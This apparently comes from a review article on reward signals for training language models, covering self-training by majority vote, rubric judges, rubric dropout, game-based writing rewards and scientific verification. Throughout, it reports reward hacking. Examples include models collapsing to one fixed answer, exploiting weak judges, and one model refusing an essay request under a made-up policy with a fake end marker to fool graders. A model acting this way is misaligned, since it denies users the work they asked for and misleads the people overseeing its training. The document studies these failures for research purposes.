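One experiment with five models compared the training updates from majority votes with those from true answers on the same attempts. Updates from correct rewards shared a direction across questions, while those from errors in the votes were about as unrelated to one another as updates from random rewards. After a correction for sampling noise, the average updates from votes and true answers pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

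The pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true rewards left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule that applied to every question ruined it. Training on true answers still produced better final results than training on votes. Even when single updates agree, thousands of them may produce different results, especially if the model's errors become more alike during training.

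### When agreement replaces truth

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority-vote answers and tested it on three competitions that weren't in the training data. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When the training questions came from the MATH collection or past AIME competitions, it roughly matched the best results of a model trained on correct answers.

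On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at around 75% of the final score from training with true answers. It then collapsed while the training reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Accuracy also collapsed in a longer run on MATH.

If a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, it can earn the maximum reward by always answering 7, even on questions it has never seen. Solving the problem also produces agreement, and early in training this is closest to what the model already does. But on hard questions, a single fixed answer is easier to learn.

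He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how a majority grows. If a share $m$ of attempts gives the majority answer, the ideal result of one round of training is

$$m_{\text{new}}=\frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta}+1-m}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its previous version. With $\beta=1$, the majority answer's share grows from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, and the analysis assumes that the same answer keeps winning. The equation doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. According to Gupta and Joshi, the majority in that study was wrong on 26% of the MATH-500 questions and 73% of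 the AIME 2024 questions.

He and colleagues then tested whether better engineering could prevent the collapse. They tried majority voting and four rewards based on the model's confidence, tuning each separately. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. One confidence reward led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. Two others led to repetition, since a model's confidence can be very high when it repeats itself. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

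To see what the model was learning, they trained it separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases the model only became more certain of the answer it had favoured at the start, right or wrong. Yet training on six problems where the rewards went mostly to wrong attempts corrected the model's answers to two other problems. This supports Wilson and colleagues' finding that improvements can spread between questions even when the rewards are wrong.

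### What an outside check adds

Self-training produces real gains, but they are limited by what a model already tends to get right. They come from making good answers more consistent and from habits that carry over to other questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which majority voting on the test questions themselves raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. But this model may have seen some of the questions before. It could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

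Training on a small set of questions is also less likely to end in collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest this is because the model soon agrees with itself on every question, so all the rewards are equal and learning stops. By then, the model may have lost abilities without a drop in its average accuracy. In one analysis that Gupta and Joshi review, average accuracy held steady or rose, although the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%.

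Some precautions need no outside information. Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse by training only on the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most. They also made training more stable by taking all the votes from the original model, so that later versions couldn't change which answers counted as correct. Neither method can correct a mistake that most of the original attempts share. Their other remedy was to stop training at the peak, which they could find by holding out 1% of DAPO as a test. This requires known answers, though only for about 174 problems.

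An outside check helps because its errors don't follow the model's, so it can reject a wrong answer that every attempt gives. It doesn't have to cover every question. Gupta and Joshi report that true answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse in one study when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose at random. Training with the Lean check on majority answers worked nearly as well as training on true answers. Even a poor outside check can help if the developer uses it cautiously. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, only 25 to 39% of the answers the tool approved were correct, but giving those answers extra weight in the vote beat ordinary majority training in all 15 comparisons. Using the tool to discard attempts made the results worse.

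## Open-ended writing and judgment

No answer key or test suite can check an essay, a piece of advice or a strategic decision. Suppose a bakery owner asks a model whether to open a second shop. There may be several good answers, such as waiting a year or trying a market stall first. Two experienced advisers may disagree about which is best, because one worries about debt and the other about missing a chance to grow. The result will take years to arrive and be hard to interpret, since a sensible plan can fail if a rival opens next door.

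*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that an answer to an open-ended request often satisfies some parts of it and not others, so a single pass or fail hides important differences. For example, an essay can be accurate but badly organised. The usual substitute for an exact check is a judge model, which is a language model that scores the answer, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric.

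### A faulty grader or a faulty standard

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) published about 20,000 medical questions, each with a rubric. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric for this question has seven criteria.

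| What the answer should do | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommend about 150 milliequivalents | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explain why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Show the calculation, then the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Use the patient's own figures | Important | 0.7 |
| Note that the figures indicate severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
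| Warn about correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 |

In one version of the method, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$), and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An answer that uses the formula and the patient's figures correctly but recommends all 780 milliequivalents should earn 1.7 out of 5.3, or 32%, if it meets no other criterion. The standard is sound, but its fourth criterion has two parts, and a careless judge might see the calculation and overlook the missing lower dose, which would raise the reward to 45%.

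An answer could meet all seven criteria and also make a false claim about another drug. Even a judge that applies every criterion perfectly would give it 100%, because none of them covers that claim.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues had two OpenAI models write the rubrics from reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question and GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, as the judge. Training worked best when the judge saw the rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. Compared with training on marks given without a rubric, this raised scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, by up to 31% in relative terms. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rose by up to 7%, also in relative terms.

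Another experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out for testing, separated the contributions of the rubric and the reference answer.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
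| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues say even their weakest rubric method is significantly better than comparing responses with a reference answer, but their table shows a difference of only 0.3 points. The best score came from combining the two methods, so someone still had to supply a good answer before training began.

GPT-4o-mini also marked the models' HealthBench answers after training, so part of the gain may come from learning to score well with that particular judge. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because the test has an answer key. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) provides similar evidence for instruction following. Training used only a judge's marks on a checklist, but the model's score rose by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether instructions were followed. However, when the generator judged its own work, it became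 too lenient, and training needed extra measures to prevent this.

### Weak and strong judges on medical questions

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied grader errors and faulty standards separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the graders' decisions.

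On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of decisions and the strong judge on 92.1%. Wrong acceptances made up 10.3% of the weak judge's decisions and 4.8% of the strong judge's. Training made this difference matter much more. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and measured how many the whole panel rejected.

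| Training judge | Medical: new acceptances the panel rejected | Science: new acceptances the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

HealthBench scores showed the same split. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

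Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for a criterion the answer only partly met, as in the bicarbonate example. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a related but different claim. Training made these mistakes more common without changing the mix of types.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes planting known biases in a judge to see whether models would find them. According to Gupta and Joshi, models began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

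Consulting three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a way to decide when to stop training without an outside judge. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric requires without seeing it. In all four training runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score did not show when to stop, because it kept rising almost to the end.

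### What the rubrics left out

A strong judge did not prevent a different problem in the same experiments, where the panel's preference depended on whether it used the rubrics. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the *untrained* model's answers on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

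Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the balance of the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be true or to avoid something carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. These are correlations, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by training a model on rebalanced versions of the same rubrics.

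Adding criteria about what to avoid may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models write such criteria poorly because doing so requires anticipating another model's mistakes.

The strong judge reduced the fall in overall quality, as judged without rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run per setting, and language models also judged overall quality.

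### Rubric dropout

A model trained against a fixed rubric has time to find a weakness in it, so Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, changed the rubric at every step. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers on other benchmarks.

With the ordinary method, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues point out that if one judge were just harsher by a fixed amount, the two scores would not move in opposite directions.

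Rubric dropout removes a random 30 to 50% of the criteria before the reward is calculated. All attempts in a GRPO group share the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A tidy bulleted list might satisfy "well organised" on every question, but it earns nothing for this when that criterion has been removed. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Subject and rubric | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 |
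|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made the decline smaller, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have kept 67.5%, ten points more than the dropout run averaged later. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who trains for a long time and has no reliable way to find the peak.

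At each of three model sizes and in both subjects, at least one of the two dropout rates beat the full rubric late in training. But picking the better of two rates makes a win more likely, and each condition had only one run, so the smaller gains could be chance.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If three criteria all reward good organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, dropout removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. Scale Labs, which presented the method on 10 September 2026, calls it a one-line fix at virtually no additional cost. The cost claim is plausible because the judge makes the same number of calls. However, dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

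### Answers that also mislead the stronger judge

These experiments use a stronger judge to detect when a model is exploiting a weaker one. That safeguard failed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The stronger judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used successfully in training. Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its marks, then trained other models to earn high marks from the small judges.

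When the small judges used in training gave a mark immediately, the models eventually earned nearly perfect marks from them, while the models' marks from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger training judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. When the small judges had learned to reason through an answer before marking it, as GPT-OSS-120B does, the marks from both judges rose together.

Reading the answers showed why. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that banned exactly this kind of essay. GPT-OSS-120B gave such answers high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

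The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in the widely used Arena-Hard benchmark. The model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A high creative-writing score from a judge model therefore doesn't guarantee that the output contains any creative writing. The Qwen models that Liu and colleagues trained did not do as well on this benchmark, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

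A judge's agreement with a better judge on ordinary answers poorly predicted what would happen in training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that graded without reasoning first scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet the models trained with them behaved very differently. Giving the larger judge rubrics raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent the exploitation. The successful trick took about 700 to 1,000 steps to emerge, longer than the 600 steps over which Yang and colleagues compared most of their runs.

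Much simpler tricks work on some judges. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judges accepted a response containing only a colon. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Informal mathematical proofs are easier to judge than essays because experts largely agree on what makes a proof valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to write and grade such proofs.

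The grader looks for faults in a proof and gives it a score, which is the generator's reward. A grader trained only to give the right score might learn to invent faults, because it could reject a bad proof for an imaginary error and still score it correctly. DeepSeek therefore added "meta-verification", a check of whether the reported faults are real, and says this greatly reduced invented faults. The generator also learns to find and fix faults in its own proof before submitting it.

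As the generator improves, its proofs become harder to grade, so the grader needs new training examples. DeepSeek labels difficult proofs automatically, using more compute to check each one, then trains the grader on them. Training alternates between improving the grader and using it to improve the generator.

This removes the need for people to label every new proof, but if all the automatic checks miss the same gap in an argument, the grader is trained to treat the flawed proof as valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results on competition mathematics but acknowledges that significant challenges remain before such systems can handle research. The method also relies on faults that can be pointed to and confirmed, which are much harder to find in a dull story or an unwise business plan.

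### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Another approach needs a reference answer but no judge. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability the model then assigns to the reference answer. Suppose that after some reasoning the model would give the reference answer 30% of the time. Sampling an answer and checking for an exact match would give a reward of 1 on 30% of tries. A method called VeriFree instead uses the probability, 0.3, as the reward. As Gupta and Joshi explain, this is equivalent on average to exact matching when there is only one correct answer.

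RLPR, a related method, uses the average probability of the tokens in the reference answer as its reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison with human labels in which RLPR gave a randomly chosen correct response a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. A model acting as verifier did so 69% of the time, and a rule-based checker 61%.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes, however, that researchers had tested both methods only on short answers of around ten words. Longer texts create two problems. First, the probability of the whole reference shrinks with its length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole has a probability of 35% at 10 tokens but only 0.003% at 100. RLPR fixes this by averaging over tokens. Second, there are many good ways to write a 500-word story, and reasoning that would lead to a better story than the reference may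 make the reference less likely. Even on short answers, probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

### Turning writing into a guessing game

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, redesigned the task so that it produces a record a program can check. Their method, SpyRL, adapts a party game in which players try to identify a spy. Five copies of a model play. Four get the full writing prompt, and the fifth, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text hidden. Each writes a story, then all five read the stories and vote on which one the spy wrote.

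The program assigned the spy, so it can check every vote exactly, and a correct vote earns a reward of 1. The writers' rewards depend on the number of votes they receive. If the spy gets $m_u$ votes, another player gets $m_j$, and the four other players average $\bar m$, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}}=-\beta(m_u-\bar m),\qquad r_j=\frac{\beta}{4}(m_u-\bar m)-\lambda(m_j-\bar m).$$

Suppose $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. The spy gets three votes, one other player gets two, and the other three get none, so $\bar m$ is 0.5. The spy's reward is −2.5, the wrongly suspected player's is −0.875, and each of the other three gets +1.125. The rewards sum to zero, so the players compete to write stories that attract less suspicion than the others' stories.

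Only the voters' reward has an exact check. The writers' reward still depends on the judgment of other copies of the model, which use writing criteria to identify the spy, so the method still relies partly on a judge. The hidden text gives that judge a question with a known answer to practise on. This improves writing only if stories that seem to come from an incomplete prompt are also worse stories. In 100 games, GPT-4o tended to rank stories with more votes lower in quality.

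Training with the game also raised Qwen3-4B's ROUGE-L score for summaries of a set of government reports from 30.2 to 36.7. ROUGE-L measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference. In creative writing, GPT-4o rated the trained model's overall response above the original model's on 81.3% of prompts from one collection and 75.1% from another.

Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with training on rubrics. GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's stories 56 to 59% of the time when the rubric judge was Qwen3.5-27B, but only 48 to 49% when the rubric judge was GPT-4o. The Qwen judge cost about $200 and the GPT-4o judge about $900. SpyRL avoided those fees, but its players also use computing because each reads five stories before voting.

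### Judge models and human readers

Liu and colleagues' longest runs had 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 answers in each, or about 1.2 million answers to mark. Suppose a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each answer. At the prices Yang and colleagues give, GPT-4o-mini would cost about $740 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about $16,600. If a person took five minutes per answer and earned $30 an hour, human marking would take 51 years of full-time work and cost about $3.1 million, or more with expert readers.

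Judge models can still take up a large share of the compute used in training. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run their reasoning judges as to train the model. Judging answers in pairs took about six times as long as marking them one at a time, because a group of eight attempts contains 28 pairs.

Good judge models agree with people on individual criteria about as often as people agree with one another. The judge models in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with human graders in medicine and science, within the range that earlier studies found between human graders. That range also means that competent people often disagree about a single criterion. But the comparison used ordinary answers, not answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge.

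Combining several judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that such training can produce writing people prefer. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous responses to 400 creative-writing prompts from two collections. They preferred SpyRL's responses to the original Qwen3-4B's on 80% of the prompts in one collection and 85% in the other. The advantage was larger for emotion and novelty than for consistency, so the gain didn't come only from including more details from the prompt. But only one student judged each prompt, so the experiment couldn't measure how often readers would disagree. It was also limited to small models and creative writing.

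There is no comparable evidence for advice. HealthBench compares a model's medical answers with criteria that physicians wrote, but it doesn't measure whether the advice helped patients.

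## Empirical science

In the empirical sciences, the verifier is an experiment or an observation. To learn whether medical advice works, for example, someone has to treat patients and record what happens to them. This kind of verification costs money and takes time, its results vary by chance, and nobody can run it millions of times from the same starting point.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a developer has $20 million to spend on checks. The Center for AI Safety's settings for SWE-Bench Pro allow each attempt to use 8 processors for up to 100 minutes. If a processor-hour costs five cents, an attempt costs at most about 67 cents. As an example of laboratory costs, the quantum computing researcher Michael Nielsen said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that scientists spent several billion dollars to determine about 180,000 protein structures. If the total was $3 billion, each structure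 cost about $17,000. The table's prices for the simple assay (a routine laboratory test) and the clinical trial are assumptions, chosen only to show the scale.

| Check | Cost of one check | Checks for $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Software test run | $0.67 | 30 million |
| Simple laboratory assay | $100 | 200,000 |
| Protein structure | $17,000 | 1,200 |
| Clinical trial | $20 million | 1 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million attempts, each checked separately. The budget would cover more than five times that many test runs. But 5.3 million simple assays would cost $530 million, and 5.3 million protein structures would cost about $88 billion. At those prices, checking accounts for nearly all of the cost of a correct example, so cheaper sampling would barely reduce that cost.

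One measurement may not be enough to show whether a change helped. Suppose an additive raises the yield of a chemical reaction by 5 percentage points, but yields from repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. To detect the improvement 80% of the time with the usual 5% significance test, a chemist needs about 63 runs with the additive and 63 without it. At $100 a run, that is $12,600 for one comparison. Detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many runs. A developer could instead reward single noisy results and let the errors average out over training, but this also takes many runs.

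Experiments can also be hard to repeat from the same starting point. A software container gives every attempt an identical copy of the project, but a patient who has taken one drug is no longer in the same condition to test a second. Doctors have to compare groups of similar patients instead, which adds more noise.

### Patel's argument from the history of science

Even unlimited experiments might not settle whether a theory is true. In a 2026 essay based on the Nielsen interview, Dwarkesh Patel criticises the idea that AI will be especially good at science because science is verifiable. He argues that it can take decades or centuries to find out whether a theory is right, and that the evidence may be misleading in the meantime.

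Patel's longest example is heliocentrism. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones over the year, much as a nearby tree shifts against the hills as you walk past. Nobody could see this shift, called stellar parallax, and Patel says the Athenians rejected the theory for that reason. The stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. Friedrich Bessel first successfully measured it in 1838, about 2,000 years after Aristarchus.

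Patel doubts that any simple test would have favoured heliocentrism when Copernicus published his version in 1543. According to Patel, it predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system and needed more epicycles, the small extra circles that astronomers added to make orbits fit. A verifier that rewarded accuracy or simplicity would have scored Ptolemy's system higher. In 1610 Galileo observed that Venus has phases like the Moon's, as Copernicus's theory implied, but Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, implied the same phases. The best case for heliocentrism came later, when Newton explained planetary orbits, falling objects and the tides with a single law of gravity.

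Proposing an unseen planet to explain an unexpected orbit worked for Uranus but failed for Mercury. Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet could be pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit turned 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed. Astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but never found it. Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity, explained the discrepancy in 1915.

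The failure to find Vulcan did not by itself refute Newton. A defender could say that the planet was too small for existing telescopes, then that dust was hiding it, then that something was disturbing the instruments. Any of these could have been true. Nielsen also cites the Pioneer spacecraft, which drifted slightly from their expected paths. Some people hoped for a new theory of gravity, but the accepted explanation is that the craft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in others. He thinks nearly all anomalies have dull explanations. A model could therefore earn high rewards by always predicting a dull explanation, but it would be wrong about Mercury.

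Better measurements can also count against a good idea. In 1815, the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Prout's followers first blamed impurities, then suggested that some weights might be simple fractions such as halves. More careful work gave 35.46, which fitted that suggestion worse. Scientists took most of a century to learn that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights, and that the weight of each isotope is close to a whole number.

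Patel concludes that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train models to make major conceptual breakthroughs. He expects a community of AI scientists would need members with different biases, each willing to pursue an unpromising idea for decades.

### Predictions are easier to check than theories

Patel's examples all concern choices between broad theories, and in all of them the early evidence misled capable scientists. They don't show how often this happens. The examples include many narrower claims that were easy to check. Le Verrier predicted that a planet would be in a particular part of the sky, and astronomers could test this with a telescope. Deciding what the success or failure of such predictions implied about Newton's theory took longer.

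Much scientific work consists of answering narrow questions, such as whether a compound dissolves in water or which of two recipes gives a higher yield. Answering them can be expensive, but it doesn't require choosing between theories of the universe. In the interview, Patel himself distinguishes predicting how a protein folds from discovering general relativity.

His history also shows that people can make progress before a decisive test. Physicists had largely adopted Einstein's special relativity before experiments around 1940 showed that fast-moving particles called muons decay more slowly, as the theory predicts. Patel suggests that if scientists' taste in theories is reliable enough, developers could build it into models without a verifier. Nielsen replies that research gets stuck where earlier methods and tastes no longer work. History also offers few scientific revolutions to learn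 from, and a modern language model's training data already includes their outcomes.

### AlphaEvolve

Some scientific problems need no laboratory, because a program can compute how good a proposed solution is. AlphaEvolve, the system behind Wei's hexagon example, is designed for these. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the system then repeats four steps:

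1. It selects a program to improve from a database of earlier ones, along with others for inspiration.
2. It gives these programs and their scores to a language model, which suggests changes to the code.
3. It runs the changed program through the evaluation function.
4. It adds the new program and its scores to the database.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. When the researchers always gave the model the same starting program instead of programs from the database, results were worse on both problems they tested.

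AlphaEvolve uses compute to find solutions, but it doesn't change its language models. A developer who wanted a better model would still have to train on those solutions. As Wei points out, overfitting to one problem is harmless here, because the user only wants that problem solved.

AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of samples from language models, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions. This makes it practical to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating each program. The user can also put easy tests first, so that bad programs fail before reaching the tests that need more compute.

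AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The saving grows when programmers apply the new method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, reaching about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

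AlphaEvolve improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The evaluation function was a simulator based on past workloads, and the researchers tested the winning rule on more recent ones. After Google put the rule into use, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix operation used to train Gemini models by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

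For the matrix operation, the score was the time the code took to run on real chips. This physical measurement is somewhat noisy, but it is quick and an engineer can repeat it under nearly the same conditions. An experiment can therefore be almost as convenient as a unit test. Other sciences are difficult when their experiments are slow, expensive or unrepeatable, and Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experimentation are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

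A computable score also has to measure the right thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

The general method doesn't depend on Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same kind matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

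### Chemistry without a laboratory

For questions about real molecules, a developer can use existing measurements. Nielsen attributes much of the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, to the 180,000 structures that laboratories had paid for, and he calls the AI a small part of the story. Such a collection is expensive to prepare, but developers can then check answers against it for almost nothing.

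Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) used this approach with reinforcement learning in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. They trained ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 640,730 chemistry problems and used three main kinds of check.

| Check | Example | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Propose a molecule with a given formula, or name the product of a recorded reaction | More than two-thirds |
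| Another model's prediction | Change a molecule so that it dissolves more easily | About 29% |
| Multiple choice from recorded measurements | Pick the molecule with a given toxicity or smell | About 2.5% |

The final training phase alone included about 1.3 million attempts (434 steps, each with 768 groups of four attempts). If a chemist had needed a $100 assay to check each attempt, the checks would have cost about $133 million. With automatic checks, the phase took four days on 384 processors.

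On held-out problems with open answers, ether0 beat general-purpose models and four human chemists, who worked without reference databases. It predicted the products of chemical reactions with 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples. A specialised program, the Molecular Transformer, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, and less than 30% when the researchers retrained it on ether0's smaller dataset. Part of ether0's advantage probably comes from its base model's earlier training on text. On multiple-choice questions, which had far less training data, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1.

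Twenty-nine percent of ether0's problems relied on another model, so Narayanan and colleagues overstate their case when they describe all their questions and answers as based on physical experiments. When ether0 proposed a more soluble molecule, a program predicted its solubility and nobody measured it. For problems about how to make a molecule, the Molecular Transformer predicted whether the proposed reaction would work. By the end of training, ether0 was better at predicting reactions than the Molecular Transformer. A model that learns from such a grader can learn the grader's mistakes, although the proposed reactions may have been easier than those in the prediction test.

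Reward hacking appeared even with simple chemical rules. Models added peroxides to reach the required number of oxygen atoms and hydrazines to raise the predicted solubility, although both groups are undesirable in drugs. Hand-written rules and learned scores of a molecule's plausibility failed to stop this. The researchers had more success rejecting any molecule with a ring or small fragment absent from their collection of known molecules. That check is fast, but it also rejects good molecules with new structures, which a chemist might most want to find. The model then used too many nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but best avoided, so the researchers added a bonus near the end of training for correct answers without them.

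Recorded data shows the results of past experiments, but not whether a new molecule would work. Records of successful reactions also contain little information about which plausible reactions fail.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

A model could also learn to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to reason about two research ideas with the same goal and predict which one was more successful. Reinforcement learning alone led to reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a small set of worked examples. With only two options, a model can easily earn a reward without understanding the ideas, since a random guess is right half the time. The comparison also doesn't show whether either idea was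 worth trying.

AI research is a good test of this approach because its experiments run on computers but still take a lot of compute. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used more than 2,600 records of experiments that took over 171,000 hours on H100 processors, or about 66 hours each. At that rate, checking 5.3 million attempts would take about 350 million processor-hours. The researchers tested 13 language models as predictors and found that giving a model more research knowledge could improve its ranking of proposed changes more than switching models or increasing its reasoning effort.

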